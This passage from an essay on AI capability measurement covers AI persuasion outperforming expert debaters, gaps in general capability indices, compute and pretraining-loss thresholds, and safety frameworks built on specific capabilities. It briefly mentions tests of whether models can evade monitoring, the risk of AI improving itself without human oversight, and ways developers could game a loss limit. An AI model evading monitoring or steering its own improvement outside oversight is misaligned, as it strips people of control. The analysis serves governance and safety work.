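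The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policy questions, were paid to research them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, they moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still did worse than the AI by 4.1 points.

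The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. So the models' advantage came from making far more points in the same conversation, not from making each point better than champions did. This is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence. Under a definition of AGI that compared only the quality of the arguments, these models would count as level with experts, despite their advantage in practice. Participants were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

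The danger has limits. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also signed up for an online study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is more attention than most campaign messages get. Someone who wanted to change an election would need to reach people repeatedly, or just before they voted. AI makes that cheaper, because one model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

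### What a general index can miss

Developers could try to predict dangerous skills from a single measure of general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how strongly each skill correlates with the index.

Suppose that a skill and the index both follow bell curves, and that the skill becomes dangerous one standard deviation above the average model's level. If the skill correlates with the index at 0.9, its standard deviation among models with an exactly average index is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, and about 1% of those models exceed the dangerous level. If the correlation is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.71 and about 8% exceed it.

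Errors in the other direction are more common. The right-hand column gives the share of models that score one standard deviation above average on the index but below average on the dangerous skill.

| Correlation between index and skill | Average index, dangerous skill | High index, below-average skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 16% |

A correlation of 0.7 would be strong by the standards of human mental tests. Even so, if 100 average models were on the market, about eight (8%) would have a dangerous skill that their index did not indicate, and anyone looking for such a model would need only one.

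These figures may also be too optimistic. Correlations are weaker among models of similar overall ability, which are often the ones an evaluator has to choose between. The calculation doesn't account for deliberate specialisation either. A developer who trains an average model heavily on one skill can raise its performance on that skill far above what the index predicts, as heavy training on computer use may have given Claude models their distinctive profile.

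Danger also depends on how capable a model is, not on how it compares with other models. If every model improves by one standard deviation while people's defences stay the same, the average model becomes as dangerous as one that used to be well above average.

### Rules based on general measures

Some laws nevertheless start from generality. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose" AI models, which it defines partly as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act gives no score or list of abilities for judging generality, so regulators use rough substitutes such as the amount of computing used in training. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also takes into account whether a model can generate language, images or video, and excludes large models built only for jobs such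 as playing chess.

The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. These rules don't cover single-purpose models, even very capable ones built for dangerous tasks. Other parts of the Act regulate certain uses of AI, including in hiring and education, whether the system is narrow or general.

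Computing power is an increasingly poor proxy for ability. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. If that is right, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which applies to models above 10²⁶, would not cover most of them. As developers find more efficient methods, increasingly capable models fall below any fixed threshold.

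#### A limit on prediction

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested pretraining loss as a measure that is closer to what a model has learned. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques that look separate are really ways to harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

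Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The proposal's central claim, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is that perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as loss falls to about 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet.

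That uncertainty is the best argument for a general measure. A list of dangerous skills covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, while a limit on general ability might also reduce the others.

However, Anthropic's chief science officer showed that loss can miss large improvements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

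| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Both columns are supposed to measure general ability, so two such measures can rank the same models differently. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

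Companies could also get around the limit. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would spot that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Kaplan worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

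Davidmanheim also points out that loss per token can mislead when models split text differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more of them than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.63, so the second seems much better although it isn't. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could easily prepare a shared set of texts.

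They support the limit despite its faults because they think that AI development urgently needs to slow down and that companies could improve the standard later. But they warn that companies would keep finding better training methods under the limit. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, AI ability could jump quickly.

### Rules based on specific capabilities

AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly start from specific dangerous capabilities rather than a definition of general intelligence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some developers name in advance the capabilities that would create intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical training to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for this by having novices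 carry out a harmless simulation, some with the model and some without, and comparing their success rates.

This approach doesn't require a definition of AGI. It measures the specific skills that could cause harm, so it also applies to a model that is bad at everything else. Its weakness is that whoever lists the skills has to guess which ones will matter, and companies guess differently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

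The tests also have to be good enough to show that a model lacks a skill. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that the risk is no higher than some level. A model's failure on a test supports that argument only if a dangerous model would have passed. Once models pass nearly every test, the results no longer show the limits of what they can do. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role they have in such rules.

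The problem is especially serious for AI research, the skill Bostrom's argument depends on. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Combining the two

Companies already mix general and specific measures. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic used a general index of this kind when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the HAWK attack, under its safety policy.

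Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss but add an index of general ability after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are directly relevant to Kaplan's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a similar approach, reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

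These measures are suited to assessing the danger of a takeoff. They would not show whether a model could break a signature scheme or raise three times as much money as a professional canvasser, so they can't replace tests of specific skills.

A general index can still help decide which models need those tests, but many models would still need them. Suppose an evaluator skips a model only if the chance that it has the dangerous skill is below 1%. On the same assumptions as before, with a correlation of 0.9, the evaluator could skip roughly the weaker half of all models. With a correlation of 0.7, the evaluator could skip only about the weakest sixth, and even that would be unsafe if a developer had trained one of those models specifically for the skill.
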